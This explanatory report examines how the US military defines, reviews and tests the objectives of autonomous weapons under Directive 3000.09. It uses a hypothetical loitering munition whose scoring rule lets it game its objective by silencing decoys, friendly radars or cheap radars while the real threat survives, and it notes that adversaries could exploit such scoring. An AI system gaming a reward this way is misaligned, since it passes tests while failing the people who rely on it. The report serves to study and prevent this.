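# How militaries set and test the objectives of autonomous weapons

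## What does it mean to give a weapon an objective?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting a target means identifying a particular person, object or group for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. Because no operator picks each target, people have to decide beforehand what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and when it must stop. The weapon's objective is what its makers and users build, train or order it to achieve, together with those limits. Procurement documents, software and daily orders each contain parts of the objective. Before a military puts the weapon into service, test teams check it against some version of that objective.

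The definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. Other governments use different wording, and international forums have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

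### Who selects the target

The Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. It was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

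A semi-autonomous weapon system is one designed to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One example is AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives onto it. Operators largely piloted earlier versions by hand and had to give up control only for the final dive, although the guidance system could keep following a selected target if the radio link failed. "Fire and forget" missiles also belong in this category if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the chosen targets are the only ones in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

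An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Anduril markets its Altius 600 and 700 drones this way, with an "operator on the loop" supervising a drone that can carry out the whole attack by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security points out that users are therefore reportedly operating a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware.

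How an operator describes the target can determine whether the operator or the weapon selects it. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, so an operator who sends a weapon against that formation has selected the target. A particular model of tank is not a specific target group, so an operator who sends the weapon against any tank of that model has left the selection to the weapon.

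### A munition over a box

In a hypothetical case, a commander plans to send strike aircraft past an enemy missile battery. The battery depends on one engagement radar to guide its missiles, while several cheaper radars nearby only scan the sky. Shortly before the aircraft arrive, a crew launches a loitering munition with orders to suppress the air-defence radars in a 10 km by 10 km box for 30 minutes. The munition homes on radio emissions, carries one warhead and has no reliable link back to the crew.

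Suppressing a radar means keeping it from working while that matters. Destroying the radar achieves this, and so does alarming its crew into switching it off. The order specifies a type of target, and the munition chooses among the radars it finds, so the weapon is autonomous by the directive's definitions.

The objective of this munition takes at least five forms between the commander's problem and the test report:

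| Form | How it might read here |
|---|---|
| Military need | The strike aircraft get past the missile battery without loss |
| Written requirement | The munition shall find and attack air-defence radars inside an area and a time that the operator sets |
| Mission order and rules of engagement | Suppress air-defence radars in this box for 30 minutes; attack nothing within 500 metres of the hospital |
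| Software goal or reward function | One point per emitter silenced |
| Test measure | Share of test sorties in which an emitter falls silent within the time limit |

The rows are not strictly chronological. Developers write the software and testers score it long before any commander writes the order. The code therefore has blanks, such as the corners of the box and the length of the mission, which the crew fills in on the day.

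The second row leaves out the aircraft mentioned in the first. Requirement writers have a decent reason to omit them, because a contractor can promise a munition that finds radars but cannot promise that somebody else's aircraft will survive. The remaining requirement is still easy to get wrong. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the usual faults in requirements for autonomous behaviour (too broad, too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, untestable) and works through an example in which engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while it grasps a tool. If they forbid contact with objects, they also forbid the grasp. If they forbid contact only with the objects on a list, they leave a loophole, since no list can include everything that might turn up in the workspace. If they remove avoidance as untestable, they are left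 with a phrase so general that the designer cannot tell what to build.

The mission order restores some of the purpose, but in a form that people understand better than machines do. It normally comes with the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, and with rules of engagement, which state when, where, against whom and how force may be used. A human pilot with the same order would know that other aircraft were following. The pilot would attack the engagement radar first and would leave friendly radars alone without being told. According to the guidebook, planners traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because they can rely on people to infer them. For an autonomous system, somebody has to write those assumptions down for both the designer and the tester.

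Limits on area and time are easy to write into a weapon's software. A purpose such as "so that the aircraft get through" is usually harder to include, because a developer must first build some representation of aircraft, air-defence batteries and which radar serves which battery. In a conventional program, the goal is a set of hand-written rules, perhaps a table of radar signals in order of priority. In reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error, the goal is a numerical score called a reward function. Training pushes the system to maximise this score and does not reward anything the score leaves out.

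The software that selects and engages targets does not have to be on the munition either. CSIS argues that a program which fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones selects and engages in the directive's sense, and should count as a weapon system itself. It describes the autonomy that militaries are working towards as a system that takes a goal and plans its own route, search and manner of attack. CSIS judges that nobody has fielded such a system end to end and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but Just Security cites reports that the V2U already completes the whole sequence without an operator. The more of the plan people leave to the machine, the more its behaviour depends on the goal they state.

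The last step is choosing a test measure. A measure of performance shows how well a system carries out one function, such as detecting a radar. A measure of effectiveness shows how far the system accomplished the mission. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends judging AI components mainly by measures of performance, and whole autonomous systems, in their mission setting, by measures of effectiveness. For the munition, the detection rate is a measure of performance and the aircraft's survival is a measure of effectiveness. The count of silenced emitters falls between the two, though it resembles a measure of effectiveness. The software already maximises this count, so testers who adopt it will share any mistake the developers made.

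### Scoring well and failing

A natural first score is one point for each emitter silenced, where an emitter is anything that gives off radio energy. A test range can detect when an emitter stops transmitting, and silencing more of them seems to mean more suppression. Each munition has only one warhead, so a developer would add up the points over many simulated sorties. At least three kinds of behaviour would earn a high total without achieving what the commander wants.

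The munition could attack decoys, which are cheap transmitters that imitate radars to draw fire. A decoy emits and can be silenced, so silencing one earns a full point even if every real radar keeps transmitting.

The munition could attack a friendly radar. Hitting one scores the same as hitting an enemy radar, and a friendly radar may be the easiest target in the search area if nobody is defending it against the munition.

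The system could also attack cheap emitters while the dangerous one survives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a cheap surveillance radar succeeds nine times in ten, and an attack on the missile battery's engagement radar, which has guns around it, succeeds four times in ten. The expected scores are 0.9 and 0.4 points. A system that maximises the score will attack the surveillance radar on every sortie, and the missile battery will still work when the aircraft arrive.

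The obvious fix is to raise the engagement radar's value to *w* points. The munition will then choose it over the cheap radars if 0.4*w* exceeds 0.9, so *w* must be above 2.25, and a value of 3 would work. But if the enemy adds guns and the chance of success falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold rises to 4.5 and the munition goes back to choosing the cheap radars. The new value works only while the conditions used to set it hold, and it does nothing about decoys or friendly radars.

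Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way that the people who wrote it did not intend. When the objective is a reward function, researchers usually call this reward hacking. Neither term implies that the system has a motive. Researchers have documented specification gaming in many learned systems, but a hand-written rule can fail in the same way.

The Pentagon's central safety term, "unintended engagement," also fails to cover the cheap-emitter case. The Department of Defense defines it as force that strikes people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. A strike on a friendly radar would count, but a strike on an enemy surveillance radar would not, because the commander ordered attacks on enemy radars. A tester who counted only unintended engagements would therefore find nothing wrong with a weapon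 that had left the aircraft exposed.

### Four causes of a bad outcome

Objective misspecification is the general name for the fault in that score: a stated objective that differs from what its authors wanted, so that a system can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing. From a distance the results can look just like those of three other faults. (The directive's own word "failure" takes in several of them at once.)

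A weapon malfunctions when it departs from its design. For example, a munition's clock might stop, so that it is still searching for targets after 40 minutes even though its objective correctly limited the search to 30.

Misperception occurs when a system has a false picture of the world but otherwise runs as designed. For example, an image classifier might mistake a bus for a missile launcher, causing the weapon to attack the bus even though its objective, to attack launchers, was sound.

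The remaining fault is applying a correct objective outside the conditions it was built for. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The instruction "Attack that formation" was clear when the operator gave it. It is now unclear whether it still permits the swarm to hunt single tanks across the area, and the directive's text does not settle the question.

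A failure counts as misspecification if the bad outcome would still have happened had every part worked, the sensors been accurate and the conditions been as expected. The cheap-emitter strike meets this test. Better engineering would not have prevented it, because a more reliable munition would be more likely to destroy the wrong radar.

Some real cases will be harder to classify. If the developers wrote "attack radars" and the seeker mistook a decoy for one, the error was in perception. If they wrote "silence emitters", the munition correctly identified the decoy as an emitter, and the error was in the wording. In the case of the friendly radar, the developers may have assumed that none would be in the box. If they recorded that assumption and a commander launched anyway, the objective was sound but the conditions were wrong for it. If nobody recorded it, the objective was incomplete. The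 Department of Defense's guidebook advises programmes to document the operating constraints they assume, which also lets investigators tell these last two cases apart.

### Checking the weapon and checking the requirement

Testers check a weapon against its objective through verification, which determines whether it meets its written requirements, and validation, which determines whether it does what its users need.

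Suppose testers verify the munition against the requirement in the table. They fly 20 sorties, and each time it finds and attacks an air-defence radar inside the area and within the time limit. Every radar it attacks is a cheap one, but it still passes because the requirement doesn't specify which radar matters. Careful reading can catch a requirement that contradicts itself, like the one for the robot arm. But if a requirement is consistent and testable, verification cannot show that it is wrong, because verification only checks whether the munition meets it.

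To validate the munition, testers go back to the first row of the table. They fly real or simulated aircraft behind the munition, past the battery, and check whether the battery can still engage them. The same 20 sorties now count as failures, and the requirement is at fault. Testers can find this fault only if the trial includes whatever the requirement left out. A trial that has no aircraft, decoys or friendly radar and only counts silenced emitters still just verifies that the munition meets the requirement, even on a larger range.

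Militaries divide this work between developmental and operational testing, and Directive 3000.09 calls for both. During design, engineers use developmental testing to look for faults and check requirements, often one component at a time and often in simulation. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions so that evaluators can judge whether it works for its mission. Most verification happens in developmental testing and most validation in operational testing, so evaluators may not discover a wrong requirement until the weapon exists and is expensive to change. To catch such errors earlier, Pentagon policy calls for developmental test work to start while officials are still drafting requirements. According to the guidebook, however, testers have often had only a minimal role in that drafting on traditional programmes.

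## What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The latest public text of Directive 3000.09 took effect on 25 January 2023, but it may no longer be in force. The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), usually called NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it.

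Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original directive in November 2012. Its definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version drops the word "human", but this changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense while the revision was under way that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

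The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

### Judgement and confidence

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders or operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further help from an operator. A Pentagon official nevertheless claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

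For the loitering munition, people exercise their judgement before launch, when they choose the 10 km box, the half hour and the kinds of target. The munition has no reliable link back to the crew, so if the order or the software doesn't match what the commander wants, nobody can correct it after launch.

The Department of Defense therefore relies heavily on testing. Together with training, doctrine and tactics, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will do three things:

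- function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures;
- complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend, and otherwise break off or ask an operator before continuing;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

In the 2012 version, the same measures were to "ensure" these results. The newer wording better reflects what tests can show. A munition that fails on 14 per cent of its sorties has a chance of 0.86 to the power of 20, or about 5 per cent, of getting through 20 independent test sorties without a failure. Twenty clean sorties therefore rule out a failure rate that high with only about 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 clean sorties. The directive sets no figure for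 "sufficient". It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it ties the standard of testing to the damage that an unintended engagement could do. The word "ensure" still appears at the start of the directive's section on testing.

More sorties help only with outcomes that the testers record as failures. If they record a destroyed surveillance radar as a success, 299 sorties will make them more confident in the wrong result.

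The word "anticipated" raises a similar difficulty, because the directive does not specify whose expectations count. An engineer who knows the munition's scoring rule would anticipate that it will attack cheap radars, but the commander who ordered the mission would not.

### Surprises and software changes

Section 3 of the directive contains the testing rules, which apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. For weapons that use AI, testers must check that the AI "is robust according to design requirements" and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new input data. NOTUS reported that the directive lacks testing protocols for AI, which is true only of detailed methods.

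Neither rule protects much against a wrong objective. A test against design requirements takes those requirements as its standard, so it may not reveal errors in them. Fast reprogramming helps once somebody has noticed a problem, but new data alone may not solve it. A munition trained on new recordings could learn to recognise another model of radar and still get one point for every emitter it silenced.

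The requirement to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" is more promising. Emergent behaviour arises when a system's parts interact with one another or with their surroundings, and no engineer designed it into any single part. An analyst who ran thousands of simulated sorties might notice that the munition never attacks the battery's engagement radar, but would need to know why the commander wanted radars suppressed to recognise this as a problem. The directive prescribes no method for the analysis.

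Section 3 also governs changes that engineers make after initial operational testing. It relies on two technical terms. An operating state is a variable, or a set of variables, that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix describes how the system can move from one operating state to another. In a simplified version for the hypothetical munition, the permitted moves might be these:

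| From | To search | To attack | To self-destruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search | Already there | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | Already there | Yes |

Suppose an update lets the munition climb away and resume its search if a radar switches off during the dive. The matrix entry for moving from attack to search changes from "no" to "yes". Under the directive, that change may require a new operational test of the whole system. Another update might add a "wait" state, in which the munition circles over a silent radar until the radar transmits again. The directive requires additional testing tailored to the new state. In both cases the director of operational test and evaluation, the Pentagon's chief overseer of such trials, decides what testers must do.

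If the developers leave the operating states and transitions unchanged but raise the value of the engagement radar from one point to three, the munition will start attacking a different radar, given the probabilities in the earlier example. Yet on this simplified model it has no new operating state or transition. The update must still undergo "appropriate" verification, validation and testing, but the stated purpose is to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. A careful programme could treat target priorities as part of the operating state, so that changing them would count as a new state. The definition is loose enough to allow this, but the directive does not require it.

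### Two approvals by senior officials

Some weapons also need senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. A working group from the Pentagon's policy, legal, technical and testing offices supports these officials.

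The Department of Defense gives the reviewers a list of checks for each occasion. The main ones compare as follows:

| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design has the capabilities that people need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that controls, tactics and training allow it |
| Limits of time, area and conditions | The design keeps to commanders' and operators' intentions, or breaks off or asks | No separate check |
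| Risks to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, along with monitoring for changed conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions | Tests assess performance and effectiveness, and show that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
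| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The two checks closest to a weapon's objective come early. Before development, reviewers consider the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" as part of the check on risks to non-targets. They would look at whether the munition might hit the hospital or a friendly radar, but their list has no check on whether it would choose the most important enemy radar. Developers may have rewritten the target-selection software by the time of the fielding review, but the list for that review has no separate item for it. The general requirement for confidence in the weapon's limits still applies, so testers cannot ignore those limits.

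Directive 3000.09 requires tests to assess a weapon's effectiveness, but it does not specify how to measure effectiveness or set a score that the weapon must reach. At the fielding stage, this requirement offers the best opportunity to check the weapon's objective, provided that testers measure effectiveness by the survival of the strike aircraft rather than by silenced emitters.

Timing also limits what the first review can change. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", a decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing process, and for others it begins after the preliminary design review. Engineers have therefore usually turned the requirement into a design before the senior officials see it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses military requirements for these weapons, including their key performance parameters. The research under secretary oversees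 the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for everything except the AI elements. For AI, the directive calls for testable requirements that put the Pentagon's ethical principles into practice. It does not expressly assign any official to compare the goal in the software with the military need behind it.

A new version of an approved weapon must be approved again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Changing the scoring rule changes the algorithm, but officials would have to decide whether the difference was substantial enough to require new approval.

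### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Many weapons do not need senior review. The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to operate autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles by engaging objects, rather than people, during sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage objects in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations;
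- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The munition fits none of these exemptions because it attacks rather than defends, its crew cannot supervise it, and it carries a warhead. A drone that operators normally use semi-autonomously would also need approval if the Pentagon intended it to have an autonomous mode.

An exemption removes the need for the two senior approvals, but the testing rules still apply. The programme's own officials make the first judgement about whether a weapon is exempt. Pentagon purchasing guidance must require them to document that judgement, and they may ask the working group for advice. Regional commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover.

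The directive also lets any official involved in senior review ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirements in cases of "urgent military need". It does not define urgency or set a time limit on the waiver. The waiver covers only the senior approvals and their checklists. Section 3 and the rule about sufficient confidence still apply, although a unit with an urgent need may have little time to satisfy them.

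Officials also have some freedom before the second approval, because "fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A military could fly the munition in a large exercise before the fielding review, and the reviewers could learn from the results.

### Would a wrong objective count as a failure?

The duty to minimise failures covers a weapon that acts on a wrong objective only if doing so counts as a failure. The Department of Defense defines failure as a loss of intended functionality, or the "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The munition that destroys a cheap surveillance radar has performed as its developers designed it, but not as the commander intended.

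The word "or" allows two readings. On the broad reading, a weapon fails if it falls short of either standard, so the munition has failed. On the narrow reading, a weapon fails only if it falls short of both, so the munition has not failed. The broad reading seems more natural for a safety policy. The directive's list of causes also supports it, because the list is open-ended and includes human error, which could cover an error in writing the requirement. However, most of the listed causes concern a system that breaks, is attacked or meets unforeseen conditions, and the list does not mention a mistaken requirement.

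The definition also doesn't specify whether the intent is that of the commander, the official who wrote the requirement or the developer. The definition of "unintended engagement" does name commanders and operators, which keeps a contractor's idea of a target from overriding theirs. But it addresses whether the weapon engaged the targets they intended, not whether the result served their purpose. Commander's intent appears in the definition only as one of the standards for unacceptable collateral damage.

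Four hypothetical outcomes show how the definitions differ. In each case, the munition's parts and sensors work properly:

| What the munition does | Is it a failure? | Is it an unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys a decoy because the score counts any emitter | Yes, on the broad reading | Arguably, since nobody meant to attack a decoy |
| Destroys a friendly radar because the score ignores ownership | Yes, on the broad reading | Yes |
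| Destroys a cheap enemy radar while the missile battery keeps working | Yes, on the broad reading | No |
| Never attacks because the score punishes every mistake too heavily | Yes, on the broad reading | No |

A further sentence in the glossary narrows the duty to minimise failure. It requires reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This wording is evidently meant to prevent a contractor from satisfying the rule by delivering a weapon that never fires.

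The same sentence makes the directive harder to apply to the case of the cheap radar. The duty requires officials to reduce unintended engagements, and this outcome is not one, even if it is a failure on the broad reading. The duty covers it only through the words "while meeting mission objectives", and the directive does not define mission objectives. The munition has plainly failed if the written objective is to get the aircraft past the battery, but it has arguably succeeded if the written objective is to suppress radars in the box.

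The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, are worded more broadly. One requires that AI capabilities be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and that people be able to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. Losing the aircraft would be an unintended consequence. A reviewer could therefore cite this principle to reject the munition, but it gives testers no procedure for finding the fault.

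### What outsiders know about the reviews

The Pentagon has published the rules for senior review but very little about how it applies them. The military technology news outlet DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed, were under review or would be reviewed. Three years later, the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

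US law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes the directive or grants a waiver. These notices help legislators follow the policy, but the public does not see the reviewers' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever sent a weapon back because its requirement was wrong. The secrecy has a sound military reason, since an enemy who knew how a munition ranks its targets could build better decoys. But it also means that claims about how rigorous the process is are based mostly on the written rules.

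### The argument over revision

NSPM-11 tells the Pentagon to update the directive and review it every year because AI is changing quickly. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive should change. It also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, so the order to deploy faster does not by itself call for less testing.

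The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This is related to objective misspecification, but the definition assumes that somebody has already set the objectives. The munition that reliably hunts whichever target scores highest is highly steerable, and a developer can redirect it by editing the score. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is more useful for finding a bad score, because people monitoring the outcomes would see that the battery was still firing.

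Supporters of revision do not all want the same changes. CSIS wants the official definition to count targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, and wants regulation, doctrine and training to change to match. Reviews would then cover more of the places where people encode objectives. Just Security would rather tighten the present definitions than replace them. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy in this field may be out of date within six months and has to take account of what adversaries are building. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the drafters wrote the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about an update, because he expects the military to want reliable weapons.

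That expectation is reasonable for malfunctions, because commanders notice and dislike them. It is less reassuring for a weapon that consistently does the wrong thing but scores well in its tests.

The main public objections come from Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) questioned whether a 90-day deadline left enough time to analyse the risks. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces. After such an incident, a host government could restrict American bases or flights. An adversary would therefore have a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

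An adversary who learned that the munition treats all emitters alike could place a cheap transmitter beside a host country's police station, and the munition would attack the transmitter as designed. The present directive addresses this kind of trick by requiring tests against adaptive adversaries, one of the protections Gallego wants to keep. He asked six questions, including whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organisation, has staff dedicated to civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported in mid-June that he had not yet heard back.

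Congress may write parts of the directive into law, which would stop the Pentagon from dropping them by revising the policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would make the senior review a legal requirement, set criteria for testing, and require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data and logic that weapons use to select targets, and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

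The records and the repository could expose a wrong objective after the event. An investigator could see from the munition's logs that it had detected the engagement radar but attacked an easier target instead. Officials would have grounds to report the case even though the munition had struck an enemy radar, because "unintended behavior" covers more than "unintended engagement". Accounts differ on how far the bill explains human judgement. Liang describes its rules on supervision and intervention as an attempt to spell out what the term means, while NOTUS reports that the text still does not explain what such judgement would look like.

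Under the House version, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would have more discretion. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. An attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed by 50 votes to 46, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. As of 18 September, the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, and the Senate could still enter those talks with only its committee's draft.

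## How is mission success defined in a test?

Directive 3000.09 requires tests of a weapon's effectiveness but does not specify how to measure it. Pentagon testers use the general definition in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that covers every kind of system. The instruction defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can execute and support its missions under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Testers therefore judge the people and the weapon together.

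For the loitering munition, the unit is the launch crew. The crew has orders to suppress radars in a set area, and the strike aircraft belong to another unit. One tester could apply the definition faithfully and leave the aircraft out of the assessment. Another could insist on including them, citing the word "support", because suppressing the radars supports the air strike. The choice depends on how officials describe the mission when they plan the test.

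### From a question to a threshold

US testers have traditionally begun with critical operational issues, which are questions a test must answer about a system's value in the field. *Operational and Live Fire Tests* (2012), a set of study notes on defence purchasing, gives this example: "Does the aircraft accomplish its mission in the battlefield environment?" According to the notes, an operational test agency writes the questions. Each military department has one, which reports to the head of the service.

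The agency then breaks each question into measures. A measure of suitability shows how well troops can use and maintain a system in the field, and covers matters such as reliability, safety and training. A National Academies glossary ties a measure of effectiveness to "an operational task or an assigned task", so it need not cover the whole mission. By that definition, the number of radars silenced is a measure of effectiveness if the assigned task is to silence radars.

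The glossary also allows testers to combine measures of performance into a measure of effectiveness. This can make a technical result look like a mission result. For example, multiplying the munition's chance of finding a radar by its chance of hitting one gives its chance of destroying a radar, but does not show which radar it would destroy.

Officials turn a measure into a pass mark by setting a threshold, the lowest value they will accept. The programme's formal baseline records a threshold for each main performance requirement, along with a more ambitious value that the Pentagon calls the "objective". This sense of the word is much narrower than a weapon's objective. The most important requirements are the key performance parameters. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a Defense Acquisition University guide, each service must review a system's progress against these parameters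 before initial operational testing. Developers therefore have a strong reason to design systems that score well on them.

### The test master plan

Officials bring these choices together in a test and evaluation master plan. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) describes the plan as an agreement between the programme manager and the testers. One part describes the mission and the system, another sets out the tests, and a third lists the equipment, people and money. The plan also contains an "integrated decision support key", which links each purchasing decision to the measures and data that officials need to make it.

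Whether a test can expose a wrong objective depends most on the mission description. Planners must describe the weapon's "mission threads", the end-to-end sequences of steps that achieve a mission. If the munition's thread ends when a radar stops transmitting, testers have no reason to include aircraft. But if it ends when the aircraft are past the missile battery, planners have to list aircraft among the test resources and pay to fly or simulate them.

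Several different people write and approve the parts:

| Item | Who writes it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance requirements | The service that will use the weapon, with advice from testers | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses them for autonomous weapons |
| Thresholds in the programme baseline | The programme office | The milestone decision authority, who decides whether a programme may enter its next stage |
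| Critical operational issues | The operational test agency | Whoever approves the plan that contains them |
| Measures of effectiveness, suitability and performance | The programme's test working group | Whoever approves the master plan |
| Test master plan | The programme manager and the working group | The director of operational test and evaluation, if the programme is on the oversight list; otherwise the milestone decision authority |
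| Plan for a single operational test | The operational test agency | The director, if the programme is on the oversight list |

The oversight list covers programmes that are very expensive, attract strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provide a critical fighting capability. A cheap munition might not be on it, in which case the official who decides whether the programme goes ahead would also approve the plan for judging it. Either way, operational testing cannot start until the approver has accepted the plan and its projected funding.

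The working group includes users, testers, intelligence and safety staff, and a representative of the requirement writers. The Department of Defense expects the group, before it drafts the master plan, to help develop the requirements and confirm that they are measurable, testable, justifiable, achievable and "relevant to the operational mission". The munition's requirement would fail the relevance criterion, and a group whose members knew about the aircraft could object to it before anyone had built anything.

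### Two designs with the same score

A workable set of measures for the munition could start by asking whether strike aircraft can get past the missile battery safely when a crew uses the munition. This is a better question than whether the munition suppresses radars. The thresholds below are invented.

| Measure | Kind | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strike aircraft that get through safely | Effectiveness | At least 95% |
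| Seconds per trial that the engagement radar transmits while the aircraft are in range | Effectiveness | Average of 10 or fewer |
| Attacks on friendly radars or within 500 metres of the hospital | Effectiveness | None |
| Share of launches after which the munition reaches the box and starts searching | Suitability | At least 95% |
| Time a trained crew needs to enter the box, the time limit and the no-strike zone | Suitability | 3 minutes or less |
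| Share of transmitting radars that the munition detects and identifies correctly | Performance | At least 90% |
| Radars silenced per sortie | Performance | None; testers only record it |

Suppose two contractors offer munition designs, and testers run 60 trials of each. In every trial, one munition flies ahead of four strike aircraft toward an air-defense battery. If the battery's engagement radar is working when the aircraft arrive, the battery shoots down one of them (in simulation). If the radar is silent, all four get through.

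The easy-target design attacks a cheap surveillance radar in all 60 trials. As in the earlier example, nine in ten of these attacks succeed, so it silences 54 radars. The battery's crew see no threat to their own radar and leave it on every time. The strike force loses 60 of its 240 aircraft.

The battery-first design circles over the engagement radar and dives only if the radar transmits. In 50 trials, the battery's crew notice the munition and switch the radar off until the aircraft have passed. In the other 10, they keep transmitting and the munition attacks, succeeding in four, its usual rate. The design therefore silences the engagement radar in 54 of the 60 trials, and the strike force loses six aircraft in the remaining six trials.

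| Result of 60 trials | Easy-target design | Battery-first design |
|---|---|---|
| Radars silenced | 54 | 54 |
| Radars destroyed | 54 | 4 |
| Share of attacks that hit | 90% | 40% |
| Strike aircraft that got through safely | 180 of 240 (75%) | 234 of 240 (97.5%) |

The designs tie on the first measure. On the next two, the easy-target design looks far better, although it saved no aircraft. The battery shot down one aircraft in four, as it would have without any munition. The number of targets destroyed is a realistic choice of measure, since the 2012 study notes give it as their example of a measure of effectiveness.

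Aircraft survival also depends on the pilots, their jammers and the skill of the battery's crew, so a contractor could fairly object to it as a measure of the munition. Testers can account for much of this by flying some trials without the munition and comparing the losses. They can also use the second measure in the list, the seconds of transmission, which the munition affects more directly. The easy-target design would fail on that measure too.

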